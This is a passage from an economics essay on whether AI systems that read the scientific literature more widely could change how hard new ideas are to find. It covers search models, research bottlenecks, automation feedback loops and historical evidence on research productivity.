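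| Lognormal | e^√(ln N) | e^√K | speeds up without limit |
| Exponential | ln N | K | same rate as K |
| Normal | √(ln N) | √K | half the rate of K |
| Gompertz | ln(ln N) | ln K | falls towards zero |
| Uniform | approaches a maximum | approaches a maximum | falls to zero |

The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has such a thin tail that even a combinatorial number of recipes can't sustain exponential growth. In the last row, there is a best possible recipe, and combining ingredients only brings researchers to it sooner.

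For the exponential and normal distributions, the exponent no longer depends on the distribution alone. Jones assumes that researchers bring new ingredients into use according to an equation with an exponent of its own:

dK/dt = δ L^λ K^(φ_K)

φ_K measures how far working with past ingredients makes it easier to evaluate the next. If the tail of the quality distribution falls off as e^(−x^β), productivity grows as K^(1/β). Converting from ingredients to productivity gives

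φ = 1 − β(1 − φ_K)

The distribution of ideas sets β, but φ_K can depend on the researchers. When β = 2, the distribution resembles a normal distribution, and raising φ_K from 0.5 to 0.8 raises φ from 0 to 0.6 without changing the distribution. If λ = 0.6 and AI does all the research, r rises from 0.6 to 1.5, so growth speeds up instead of slowing down.

So access can matter a lot even if the supply of ideas is fixed. An ingredient that no researcher can combine with anything adds nothing to K. A researcher who understands more of what is known can form more recipes, and in this model the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset the scarcity of good ones. As with κ, though, a one-time gain in access would raise productivity without changing φ_K.

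The historical estimate of φ can't distinguish this model from Kortum's. A φ of −2.1 requires β(1 − φ_K) to equal 3.1. β could be 3.1 with φ_K at zero, or 2 with φ_K at −0.55. In the second case, each ingredient is harder to evaluate than the last, and AI might help. In Kortum's model, a Pareto distribution with α = 3.1 gives the same φ, and better reading plays no role.

The main difficulty with Jones's model is the amount of evaluation it requires. Adding one ingredient to a set of 40 creates about a trillion new recipes. Jones replies that researchers can reject most bad combinations immediately, such as the "chicken ice cream" that the economist George Akerlof once joked about, just as chess grandmasters often find the best move without working through every line of play. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-breaking recipes per researcher also stays constant, so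 the number that deserve serious attention remains manageable. Jones adds that research teams may have grown because evaluating the best recipes takes more people, which would make φ_K negative.

These replies imply that evaluating combinations matters as much as reading. If researchers can evaluate only pairs of ingredients, 1,000 ingredients give them about 500,000 pairs, and the best pair has a productivity of about 13. With 10,000 ingredients, the best pair reaches about 18. If researchers could evaluate every combination, the same increase in ingredients would raise productivity from about 690 to about 6,900. An AI system that read ten times as much but still tried only simple combinations would gain little from the extra reading.

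In Jones's model, the thin-tailed distribution also makes the percentage gap between the best idea and the second best shrink over time. If firms earned profits only from that gap, the reward for innovation would shrink too, and differences in productivity between firms would fade. Jones acknowledges that this doesn't match the facts, which need a separate explanation. The patent evidence still favours thin tails over Kortum's assumption, but it doesn't establish that researchers search close to the full set of combinations.

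### Predicting which ideas to test

AI systems might do the sorting that Jones's model requires. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* models research as a sequence of costly tests, in which a predictive model ranks the candidates and researchers test the most promising ones first. Better rankings shorten the expected search and can raise the chance of finding something. Whether they also change φ depends on how prediction quality changes as knowledge grows.

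In Kortum's model, if an AI system can reliably pick the best of ten untested ideas, each test is worth ten random draws. This has the same effect as having ten times as many researchers, so φ stays at 1 − α.

Now suppose the system improves as it learns from past discoveries, so that each test is worth A^μ random draws. The number of effective draws per period becomes L A^μ, and

φ = 1 − α + μ

Guided search now affects the exponent. But with α = 4 and λ = 1, automated research accelerates only if μ exceeds 3. Each time productivity doubles, the system would have to pick the best idea from a group more than eight times as large as before. Such steady improvement is possible in principle, but a single impressive improvement in prediction isn't evidence for it. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it eventually stops, which is why their parameter θ falls to zero.

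The simplest search models also leave out the correlation between similar recipes that prediction requires. Jones assumes that each recipe's productivity is independent of every other recipe's, even when they share nearly all their ingredients. If that were true, past experiments would contain no information about untested recipes, and no system could predict which would work. But if similar recipes have similar results, a trillion recipes amount to far fewer than a trillion independent chances of finding something exceptional. Jones leaves this case for future work, though he expects his results to hold if the similarity fades quickly enough.

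Existing prediction tools depend on what researchers already know. In *Prediction Technologies and Innovation*, Clancy discusses Phaser, a program released in 2003 that helped biologists work out protein structures from X-ray data, but only for proteins closely related to ones whose structures were already known. A tool like this makes searching near known results more productive but leaves distant possibilities about as hard to reach as before.

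Newer tools may do more to move research into neglected areas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research increased on proteins with no previously known structure, relative to proteins whose structures researchers already had. This is evidence that prediction can redirect research, but much weaker evidence about φ, because the extra work on newly accessible proteins could be a one-time gain.

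Defenders of the fixed-supply view can also reply more generally that if AI helps researchers take the best ideas first, they run out of good ideas sooner. Suppose 1,000 compounds are available, ten of them work as drugs, and a laboratory can test 100 a year. Testing at random finds about one drug a year for ten years. A system that ranks all ten working compounds in the top 100 finds every one in the first year and none in the next nine. The laboratory gets its drugs much earlier, which is valuable, but by the end of the decade it has found no more than it would have by testing at random.

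Random testing in this example has a constant success rate until the compounds run out. Research gets harder over time only when researchers can tell which candidates are promising and test those first. Better predictions therefore make the decline steeper, at least within a fixed pool. An economist who observed the laboratory before and after its predictions improved would see many discoveries in a short time, then a sharp fall in research productivity, and might conclude that φ had fallen.

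This reply is strongest when the pool is small compared with the number of tests. If there were a million compounds and 10,000 of them worked, a system that succeeded in one test out of ten would find ten drugs a year for a thousand years, though their average value might still fall because researchers would take the best ones first. The reply also requires the pool to stay the same while researchers search it.

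### Discoveries that change what is left to find

Discoveries can add to the pool of ideas. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economic historian Joel Mokyr's examples of microscopes and X-ray crystallography, a method for working out the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. Both came from earlier research and let scientists investigate things they previously couldn't. Progress in one field can therefore continue after another has slowed. The online post *To what extent have ideas and scientific discoveries gotten harder to find?* includes the argument that physicists have already made the important discoveries in their field, while biology and machine learning still advance quickly. That is one person's impression, but it illustrates how ideas could run out in one field without running out everywhere.

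Kortum's 1994 paper leaves out knowledge spillovers. He says he did this to keep the model simple, not because he assumes they are unimportant. He suggests that later work could let successful research create general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques.

The effect on φ is easy to calculate. Suppose the quality of a typical draw rises as A^σ. A new draw then has less far to go to beat the best existing idea, and the exponent becomes

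φ = 1 − α(1 − σ)

The original model has σ = 0, so φ is −3 when α = 4. Raising σ to 0.5 makes φ −1, and raising it to 0.75 makes φ zero. With λ = 1, automated research accelerates once σ passes 0.75. The result that the distribution alone determines φ therefore depends on assuming that knowledge never improves what researchers draw.

Jones argues that new fields are still compatible with a single fixed distribution, which can cover every recipe that will ever exist even though some depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone, radio and semiconductors, which were among its ingredients. In this account, discoveries increase the number of recipes people can reach without changing the distribution. This weakens the fixed-supply view in a different way, because a fixed distribution of all possible ideas then does not imply a fixed φ.

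Researchers can also reach different kinds of recipe by searching in different places. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites Lee Fleming's 2001 finding that inventions using unfamiliar components and combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, with more failures and more breakthroughs. When only the best result counts, greater variation can be worth a lower average. An AI system that could work across distant fields might therefore find better ideas than a specialist making the same number of attempts. But if the results are merely more spread out, the best one improves by a fixed proportion and φ doesn't change. To change φ, distant combinations would have to come from a distribution with a thicker tail.

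None of this shows that wide reading changes the pool. Astronomers found fainter asteroids because engineers built better telescopes, and X-ray crystallography required equipment and experiments as well as knowledge of earlier work. If instruments and new fields do most to offset depletion, φ could be well above the value in Kortum's model and still respond little to AI systems that read the whole literature. AI could raise φ by helping people invent new instruments, but someone would still have to build and use them.

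New instruments and fields also tend to arrive irregularly. In his 2005 survey, Jones saw no reason for research productivity to change smoothly as knowledge accumulates. It might fall for decades while researchers exhaust a set of ideas, then rise after a discovery that opens another. A φ estimated over a century would average those periods, so it could be a poor guide to the next few decades even if AI had no effect on φ.

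## The case that wider reading brings a one-time gain

The intermediate position is that AI researchers get more out of the literature than people do, which speeds up research but does not change φ. On this view, human reading limits do hold research back, but replacing them with much higher limits multiplies output by a fixed factor without changing the long-run growth rate.

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues a version of this position in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He keeps φ fixed and concludes that a surge in AI capabilities will probably have larger effects at first than in the long run. His argument is more about research bottlenecks than reading, so it helps to start with a simpler equation that isolates the reading limit.

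### What a reading limit does to φ

The equation is an illustration, not a published model:

dA/dt = L^λ K^a A^(−d)

K is the knowledge one researcher can use. The exponent a measures how useful that knowledge is, and the exponent d measures fishing-out. They correspond to s and f in the earlier formula φ = κs − f, but K no longer has to be a power of A.

φ now depends on what happens to K as the stock grows. The table uses λ = 0.6, a = 1 and d = 0.2.

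| Knowledge one researcher can use | Formula for φ | φ in the example | Returns parameter r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | −d | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| A^κ, with κ = 0.5 | aκ − d | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| The whole stock | a − d | 0.8 | 3 |

If there is a fixed limit on how much past knowledge researchers can use, a bigger stock doesn't help them. Easy discoveries still run out, so fishing-out is the only effect left in the exponent. If AI does all the research under such a limit, r is λ/(1 + d). This is below one for any λ up to one, so growth slows no matter how high the limit is.

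Suppose the stock of knowledge has just reached the limit of what a person can use, and AI researchers arrive with a limit a thousand times higher. They can use the whole stock, so K grows with A and φ is a − d. Once the stock has grown a thousandfold, it reaches the new limit and φ falls back to −d. From then on, the higher limit has only a level effect: at any given size of the stock, the flow of discoveries is 1000^a times what it would have been under the old limit.

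In practice, the literature long ago outgrew what a person can use, which shortens the period when φ is higher. If the stock is already a hundred times what a person can use, usable knowledge jumps a hundredfold on the first day, and φ is higher only while the stock grows by another factor of ten. If the stock is already a thousand times what a person can use, the whole gain arrives at once and φ never changes.

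A one-time gain can still be large. At a = 1, raising the limit a thousandfold eventually makes the flow of discoveries 1,000 times as large for a given stock. The factor is about 32 at a = 0.5 and about 2 at a = 0.1. Historical estimates of φ don't show which value of a is right, because they are net figures.

Charles Jones illustrates how large a level effect could be. In his benchmark, tripling the number of researchers eventually raises living standards by 44 percent, and multiplying it by seven raises them by 91 percent. If half of such a gain came within a century, he calculates, annual growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Wider reading that made every existing researcher three times as productive would have the same effect as tripling their number.

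When AI does the research, even a temporary rise in φ can greatly increase the stock of knowledge. In an example using the values in the table, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A, and the stock starts at the old limit, growing at 10 percent a year. While researchers can use everything, growth accelerates, and after 23 years it reaches about 158 percent a year. Then the new limit binds and growth slows, returning to 10 percent about 16 years later. By then the stock is 100,000 times its starting level. Under the old limit, it would have grown about sevenfold over the same period.

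That result depends on a high value of a. At a = 0.5, growth slows from the beginning, even while researchers can use the whole stock, because λ + a − d is only 0.9.

### How long the higher exponent lasts

Bornmann and Mutz, in *Growth rates of modern science*, used the publication dates of the works that scientists cite to estimate how fast the scientific literature has grown since the mid-1600s. They found growth of 8 to 9 percent a year from the period between the world wars to 2010. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, takes 80 to 90 years.

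Other estimates are lower. Milojević, writing for the OECD, reports that several studies found a doubling time of 9 to 15 years. *The strain on scientific publishing* reports about 47 percent more indexed articles in 2022 than in 2016, or 6.6 percent more a year. A later paper with the same title as Bornmann and Mutz's, *Growth Rates of Modern Science*, combined four databases and found growth of 4.1 percent a year, but that average goes back to the beginning of modern science.

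| Growth of the literature per year | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | The same, if AI makes the literature grow ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 8.5 years | 85 years | 8.5 years |
| 6.6% | 11 years | 108 years | 11 years |
| 4.1% | 17 years | 172 years | 17 years |

If human researchers kept writing the literature at their usual pace, a thousandfold rise in reading capacity could keep φ higher for about 85 years. If AI researchers wrote it ten times faster, the gain might last about eight and a half years. These are upper limits because they assume that the stock of literature starts at the human reading limit. If it starts at a hundred times that limit, the gain would last about 28 years in the first case and less than three in the second.

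The figures in the last column hold only if the growth rate itself rises tenfold and stays there. In the first row, the literature would then double about every ten months. If AI instead led scientists to publish ten times as many papers a year, and that higher output then grew at the usual 8.5 percent, the literature would still take about 57 years to grow a thousandfold.

Papers are also a poor measure of knowledge. Ten papers that report the same result take about ten times as long to read as one, but give a researcher little more to use. Many repetitive papers could therefore use up reading capacity while adding little to A.

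### Whether reading capacity can keep up

The calculation so far assumes a fixed limit on how much AI can read. This assumption is the weakest part of the case for a one-time gain, because AI systems improve. If their reading capacity kept growing as fast as the stock, researchers could use the same share of the stock indefinitely and φ would stay at a − d.

The growth that this requires may be modest. Suppose reading capacity grows at a rate k, for reasons unrelated to A, while the human research workforce grows at n. As long as capacity is smaller than the stock, long-run growth is

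g = (λn + ak) / (1 + d)

With the values in the table and n at 1 percent, growth is 0.5 percent a year if capacity stays constant and about 1.3 percent a year if capacity grows 1 percent a year. If capacity grows faster than 3 percent a year, it catches up with the whole stock, and growth settles at 3 percent a year.

Computing power has been growing far faster than that. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace it grows a thousandfold in under six years. The paper also cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. More computing power and better models could both keep raising K, at least while these trends last.

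But more computing power raises K only if it lets each researcher use more knowledge. A laboratory could instead use it to run more copies of the same model, which raises L but not the amount of knowledge each copy can use. The total amount of reading also depends on whether the copies share what they learn. If the number of researchers and the size of the literature both double, total reading quadruples when every researcher reads everything separately, but only doubles when one model learns the literature in training and all its copies share the result.

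Finding connections between papers takes more computing power than reading them. A literature ten times as large contains about a hundred times as many pairs of papers, so a system that compared every pair would need its computing power to grow at about twice the literature's percentage rate. Good search methods could avoid most comparisons, but only by relying on guesses about which ones are worth making.

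Some improvements would give only a one-time gain. A longer context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) would do so if its length then stayed fixed. So would a better index of existing papers if it became less useful as the literature grew. Human reading speed could also become the limit again if people had to understand each result before AI researchers built on it.

Mi and colleagues model a world in which people remain essential in this way. AI condenses existing knowledge, and people think up new ideas from the condensed version. AI's capability grows at a constant rate m, and long-run growth is m/ν, where ν is the percentage by which the knowledge stock grows when productivity rises 1 percent. If m is 1 percent and ν is 0.5, productivity grows 2 percent a year, even with a constant population. Doubling AI's capability once, without changing how fast it improves,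 eventually quadruples productivity but leaves long-run growth at 2 percent. If AI stopped improving, the unprocessed literature would overwhelm people and growth would fade.

Mi and colleagues assume the value of m, so we can't use their model to determine whether AI will keep improving. The model does show why a long series of one-time gains can add up to more than a one-time gain. If developers raise reading capacity tenfold every time the stock grows a hundredfold, the access exponent κ averages 0.5 over the period, even though each improvement has only a level effect. The case for a one-time gain is therefore much stronger for any one AI system than for a succession of better ones.

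### When reading is one task among many

Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any limit on reading. He describes research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, in which poor performance on one task holds back the whole project. In his main example, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, an average that gives most weight to the weakest ones. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − s)². If s is one-third, roughly the non-labour share of research spending in the United States, the factor is 2.25.

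If reading takes up a fifth of research spending, the same formula implies that making it a thousand times more productive would speed up progress by only 54 percent. Making it infinitely productive would add just two more percentage points. The thousandfold case corresponds to an a of about 0.06 in the earlier equation.

The gain in growth also fades. Suppose φ is −2.1 and research effort grows just fast enough to sustain 2 percent productivity growth. The 54 percent boost initially raises growth to about 3.1 percent, but half of the extra growth disappears within about eight years. Productivity ends up 15 percent higher than it would have been without the boost.

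These figures count reading only as a task that AI does faster. A researcher who has read more may also choose better questions and design better experiments, which would make every other task more productive. Jones acknowledges that combining wide-ranging knowledge may be an essential advantage of AI, and that his model of creative search is simple. His framework is more convincing about the effort of searching the literature than about the value of what a researcher finds there.

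The gains are much larger if AI takes over other tasks too. In his example, infinitely capable AI that takes over a quarter of the tasks people now do speeds up progress at most fourfold, while AI that takes over 90 percent of them could speed it up 225-fold. φ still doesn't change, so if it is below one, the jump in growth fades unless research effort keeps growing.

### More research effort from the same knowledge

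Better technology can keep adding to research effort, which can look much like a rise in φ. More knowledge makes the economy richer, so people can spend more on computers and laboratory equipment, which are then used to produce more knowledge. This can happen even if researchers get no better at using past discoveries.

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, separate the two effects. Their direct exponent measures how past knowledge affects new ideas when research spending stays the same. Their effective exponent also includes the effect of the extra research spending that knowledge makes possible. Suppose the direct exponent is −0.5, one percent more knowledge raises output and research spending by one percent, and one percent more spending raises the flow of ideas by 0.6 percent. The effective exponent is then −0.5 + 0.6, or 0.1, so past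 knowledge increases the flow of ideas overall, even though it makes discovery harder at any given level of spending.

Charles Jones's model of automated research works through the same channel. He writes β for 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If machines do a share α of research tasks, and M and R are the amounts of machinery and human labour in research, then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) M^α R^(1−α)

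In the long run, the stock of machines grows in proportion to output, and output grows in proportion to A times the number of workers. Substituting this for M raises the exponent on A from 1 − β to 1 − β + α. With the population growing at rate n, long-run growth is

g = n / (β − α)

The table takes n as 1 percent.

| Share of research tasks that machines do (α) | Growth if φ = 0.3 (β = 0.7) | Growth if φ = −2.1 (β = 3.1) |
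|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.32% |
| 0.25 | 2.2% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.38% |
| 0.7 | explosive | 0.42% |
| 1 | explosive | 0.48% |

Automating half of research more than triples long-run growth if φ = 0.3, but automating all of it raises growth by only 50% if φ = −2.1. People still produce all the goods in this version of Jones's model, so the supply of machines remains tied to the size of the workforce. If machines replaced people in production as well, growth would explode, provided there were no best possible idea.

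Some evidence suggests that AI makes research depend more on equipment. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected data on 151 deep learning models for two computer vision tasks and estimated how much progress depended on computing power and how much on researchers' skills. Their results imply that a competitive firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. They calculate that if the rest of American research came to work the same way, productivity growth would be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years, with the exponent on past knowledge unchanged. That is a large extrapolation from computer vision, where more computation was unusually helpful.

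### Feedback between several technologies

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of feedback to a network of research fields. Better chips help software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps chip designers. They call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research and computing power. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

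A simplified case shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does all the research in software and chip design, and that research effort in both fields grows with the product of software quality and chip quality. If one percent more effort eventually makes software 0.5 percent better and chips 0.4 percent better, together they add 0.9 percent to effort, so each round of progress is smaller than the last. If higher output also pays for another 0.2 percent, the total is 1.1 percent, so each round is larger than the last and growth becomes explosive. This happens even though neither field has a returns parameter above one on its own and φ hasn't changed in either.

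The full model keeps φ fixed too. Davidson and colleagues take the strength of diminishing returns in each technology from historical estimates, including those of Bloom and colleagues. In the model, automation changes how much research the economy can do, but not how hard ideas are to find. Their results therefore don't depend on AI reading more widely than people, and would hold even if φ depended only on the ideas themselves.

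They calculate that growth would become explosive if AI automated 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including the production of goods. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of goods, because diminishing returns in hardware have historically been much weaker than elsewhere. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

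Those numbers rest on the assumption that plentiful output from automated tasks can make up for slow progress in the tasks that only people can do. Benjamin Jones reports evidence against this for research. He and Ahmadpoor published estimates for hundreds of fields in 2019, and in the typical field the bottlenecks were about as strong as in his harmonic-mean example. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. Charles Jones makes the same point about the whole economy in *AI and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive.

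Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but leave them out of the 13 percent figure. They find that growth can still explode with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They make a good case that growth could accelerate without any change in φ, but the 13 percent threshold looks too low for an economy with strong bottlenecks.

Feedback through machines also makes it harder to measure whether AI has raised φ. The definition of φ holds research effort constant, and once machines do research, effort has to include them. Suppose the true φ is 0.3 and machines do half of all research tasks. An economist who counted only human researchers would estimate an exponent of 0.8 on the knowledge stock, and might conclude that AI had made past knowledge far more useful. To avoid that mistake, the economist would need to measure the researchers' computing power and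 equipment as well as their number.

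## What the history of research says about the two causes

Historical estimates of φ reflect both the scarcity of ideas and the limits of human researchers, but some evidence helps separate the two. Over the twentieth century, inventors' careers and teams changed in ways that a growing burden of knowledge would explain. Wars and new institutions also sometimes changed what researchers had access to without changing which ideas were left to discover.

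### The fall in research productivity

Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 paper gave the φ of −2.1, define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate the effective number of researchers for the American economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this number rose 23-fold while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. It fell about 5 percent a year, halving every 13 to 14 years.

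The result depends a little on the choice of wage. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and the graduate wage then understates how much the pay of an equally able researcher has risen. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculation with GDP per person in place of wages and finds a decline of 4.4 percent a year. The table gives some of these GDP-based results. The values of φ assume λ = 1.

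| What they measured | Change in research productivity per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930–2015 | −4.4% | −1.6 |
| Transistors on a chip, 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 0.8 |
| American agriculture, 1970–2007 | −2.4% | −0.5 |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −8.7% | −5.3 |
| Cotton yields, seed and crop-protection research, 1969–2009 | +2.4% | 2.8 |
| Sales of publicly traded firms, three decades | −10.3% | 0 |

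Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet φ for chips is much higher. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year, so each percentage gain made the next one only slightly harder. Corn yields, by contrast, grew by about 1.4 percent a year while seed research expanded rapidly. Part of the wide range in φ comes from the units, since a count of transistors and a crop yield measure knowledge very differently. The blog Nintil notes that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and also found that ideas were getting harder to find.

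These figures can't separate the two causes, because growth and spending don't measure how much of the existing knowledge researchers could use. In the formula φ = κs − f, the −1.6 for the whole economy could come from researchers who keep up with everything while easy ideas run out quickly (κ = 1, s = 1 and f = 2.6). It could also come from researchers who fall behind while ideas run out more slowly (κ = 0.4, s = 1 and f = 2.0). Narrowing the study to one crop or one product doesn't help, because the people working on it are also limited in how much existing knowledge they can use.

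Drug research shows that one cause can easily be mistaken for the other. Bloom and colleagues compare the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year with the industry's research effort. Effort rose ninefold after 1970. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 the overall decline was a factor of 5. A recovery that large in seven years is hard to explain if the only cause is that good drugs are running out, although a count of approvals ignores how valuable each drug is.

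Bloom and colleagues mention Akcigit and Liu's suggestion that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends. In the data, a company that repeats a rival's failed experiment because it lacks information about the failure looks like one that has run out of ideas. An AI system that had read every published paper would lack this information too, because companies seldom publish their failures.

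### Longer training, narrower expertise and larger teams

If researchers have more to learn, they can study for longer or master a narrower field. People with narrower expertise then need collaborators. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Benjamin Jones tested these predictions on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Teams grew by about 17 percent per decade, and inventors became about 6 percent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

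Jones also found that inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams in fields where patents built on a deeper body of earlier work, as the theory predicts. But the age at first patent hardly differed between fields. In his model, this is because people entering a deep field narrow their expertise instead of training for longer.

The change in age is larger among the most successful researchers. In *Age and Great Invention* (2005), Benjamin Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors at the end of the twentieth century were about six years older when they made their noted contributions than those at the beginning, and about eight years older when they started producing major ideas. They didn't make up for the late start by becoming more productive after early middle age. If a researcher's productive years once ran from 23 to 55, starting at 31 would cut them by a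 quarter.

This loss is real, but very little of it shows up in the estimates of Bloom and colleagues, because they count research spending and most of the extra years of training come before anyone is paid to do research. Longer training leaves each person fewer years for research but doesn't necessarily lower their output per year. It would lower that too if people are most creative when young, a possibility Jones raises. Otherwise, the age data do little to show that the burden of knowledge caused the measured decline, though they are good evidence that the burden exists.

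The trends could have other causes. Teams may have grown because email made collaboration easier or because experiments needed more expensive equipment. Scientists may train for longer because they are competing for a limited number of jobs. The forum post *Against the burden of knowledge* lists the same trends in age, teamwork and specialisation but rejects the usual explanation for them.

Soviet mathematics provides a better test. Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the West for decades and were much stronger in some subfields than in others. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a large body of their work that was unfamiliar in the West became available at once. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) compared the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest with those where they had been weak. Easier communication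 should have affected both groups of subfields, and theoretical mathematicians need little equipment, so communication and equipment are unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

Teams grew more in the Soviet-rich subfields after 1990. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), an earlier version of the study, also found that mathematicians in those subfields increased their citations of Soviet work more and became more specialised. These findings make it much more plausible that a sudden increase in what there is to know leads people to specialise and collaborate. But they don't show that each mathematician discovered less as a result, since new material can also make collaboration more rewarding by giving people more to combine.

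Borjas and Doran (2012) studied how the arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected mathematical output in the United States. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet research became less productive and wrote fewer highly influential papers, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total amount of American mathematics.

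This result doesn't fit well with a simple reading of the idea production function, in which more researchers with more usable knowledge should produce more. The most likely explanation is that the number of university posts and journal pages grew much less than the number of mathematicians. This suggests that better access to knowledge can do less for total output than expected when research institutions don't expand with it.

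Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, argue that readers and reviewers with too many papers to read have little time for unfamiliar work and rely on papers that everyone already knows. They analysed more than 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and found that citations are more concentrated when a field publishes more.

ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging* gives figures for electrical engineering. When the field published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of papers received about 9 percent of citations and the bottom half received 44 percent. When it published more than 100,000 a year, the top 1 percent received almost 17 percent and the bottom half received 20 percent. On average, papers in the bottom half therefore went from receiving 88 percent of the field's mean citation count to 40 percent.

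This might be a case where the access exponent κ is below 1, with researchers using a falling share of a growing literature. But the field also got older as it grew. In their supplement, Chu and Evans acknowledge that young fields may explore many directions until they settle on a fruitful set of core papers, which then helps the field grow, a possibility they can't rule out. If the neglected papers are mostly unimportant, researchers lose little by ignoring them. The study shows that attention has become more concentrated, but not how many useful ideas people missed.

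### When access changed and the ideas did not

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies kept them apart into the 1920s. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), used this break to estimate the importance of access to the best research. After 1914, scientists cited recent work from abroad less often, and the titles of papers from the opposing camps became less similar.

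Scientists who cite leading research are more likely to write highly cited papers, but that alone doesn't show that access helped them. The three economists explain on an LSE blog that the most productive scientists may simply cite each other, as the quantum physicists of the 1920s and 1930s did. They use the war to compare scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on it from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, but the first lost access to much more of the research it depended on.

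The scientists who had relied on foreign work became less productive by comparison. They introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer of their new terms later appeared in patents. Both groups had the same undiscovered ideas left to find, so a scarcity of ideas can't explain the difference. This is the best historical evidence that access to knowledge affects discovery.

The history of research gives less support to the idea that reading everything would transform science. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that when scientists lost access to papers during the war, productivity fell twice as much for those who relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who relied on the top 3 percent. A small number of outstanding papers seems to matter far more than the rest. Modern researchers can already get most of the outstanding ones, so the papers that only AI has time to read may add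 much less than the ones these scientists lost. The wartime scientists also kept their libraries of older work, so they lost mainly recent research.

Access can also depend on physical materials. A biologist who wants to build on a published result may need the same cells or bacteria, and the original laboratory may have lost or contaminated them. Biological resource centres, which MIT News calls "living libraries", check these materials and supply them to other scientists. Furman and Stern (2007) argued in *A Penny for your Quotes?* that without such an arrangement, researchers have to reinvent what others have already made.

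The benefit is hard to measure because centres tend to collect materials from important discoveries, which would have attracted attention anyway. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, dealt with this by studying materials that moved to a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific importance. They compared citations of the associated papers before and after the move with citations of similar papers whose materials hadn't moved. They found that the centres increased the influence of existing discoveries on later research.

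Citations measure how much scientists use a discovery, though, and some of the extra citations may have been drawn from other papers, so the study doesn't measure how much total discovery rose. The centres also provided reliable samples, which reading can't replace, so an AI system may still need them even if it finds the right paper immediately.

Both studies identify an effect of access on research, but neither identifies an effect on φ. In the earlier equation with a reading limit, dA/dt = L^λ K^a A^(−d), access changes usable knowledge K while the total stock A stays about the same. This change in K could help estimate a, the value of having more usable knowledge. An effect on φ would appear only as a gap between the two groups that widened as knowledge accumulated.

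The widening would be hard to detect. Suppose φ is 0.2 higher for the group with better access, and the knowledge stock, measured by productivity, grows 2 percent a year. Over twelve years, roughly the length of the war and the boycott, the stock grows by 27 percent. The gap in output would widen by only about 5 percent, on top of any drop that came with losing access. Economists would have to find that small change in data from years when the war disrupted laboratories, careers and publishing.

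### Estimates that find no fishing-out

Some economists deny that ideas have become scarcer. In *Are ideas being fished out?*, Klüppel and Knott (2023) object that Bloom and colleagues inferred depletion from falling research productivity without testing for it directly. They estimated the idea production function from data on American firms and found a φ of 1.02 to 1.24, so knowledge production rises at least in proportion to the existing stock. They also found that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm increased over time, when it should have fallen if good ideas were running out for everyone.

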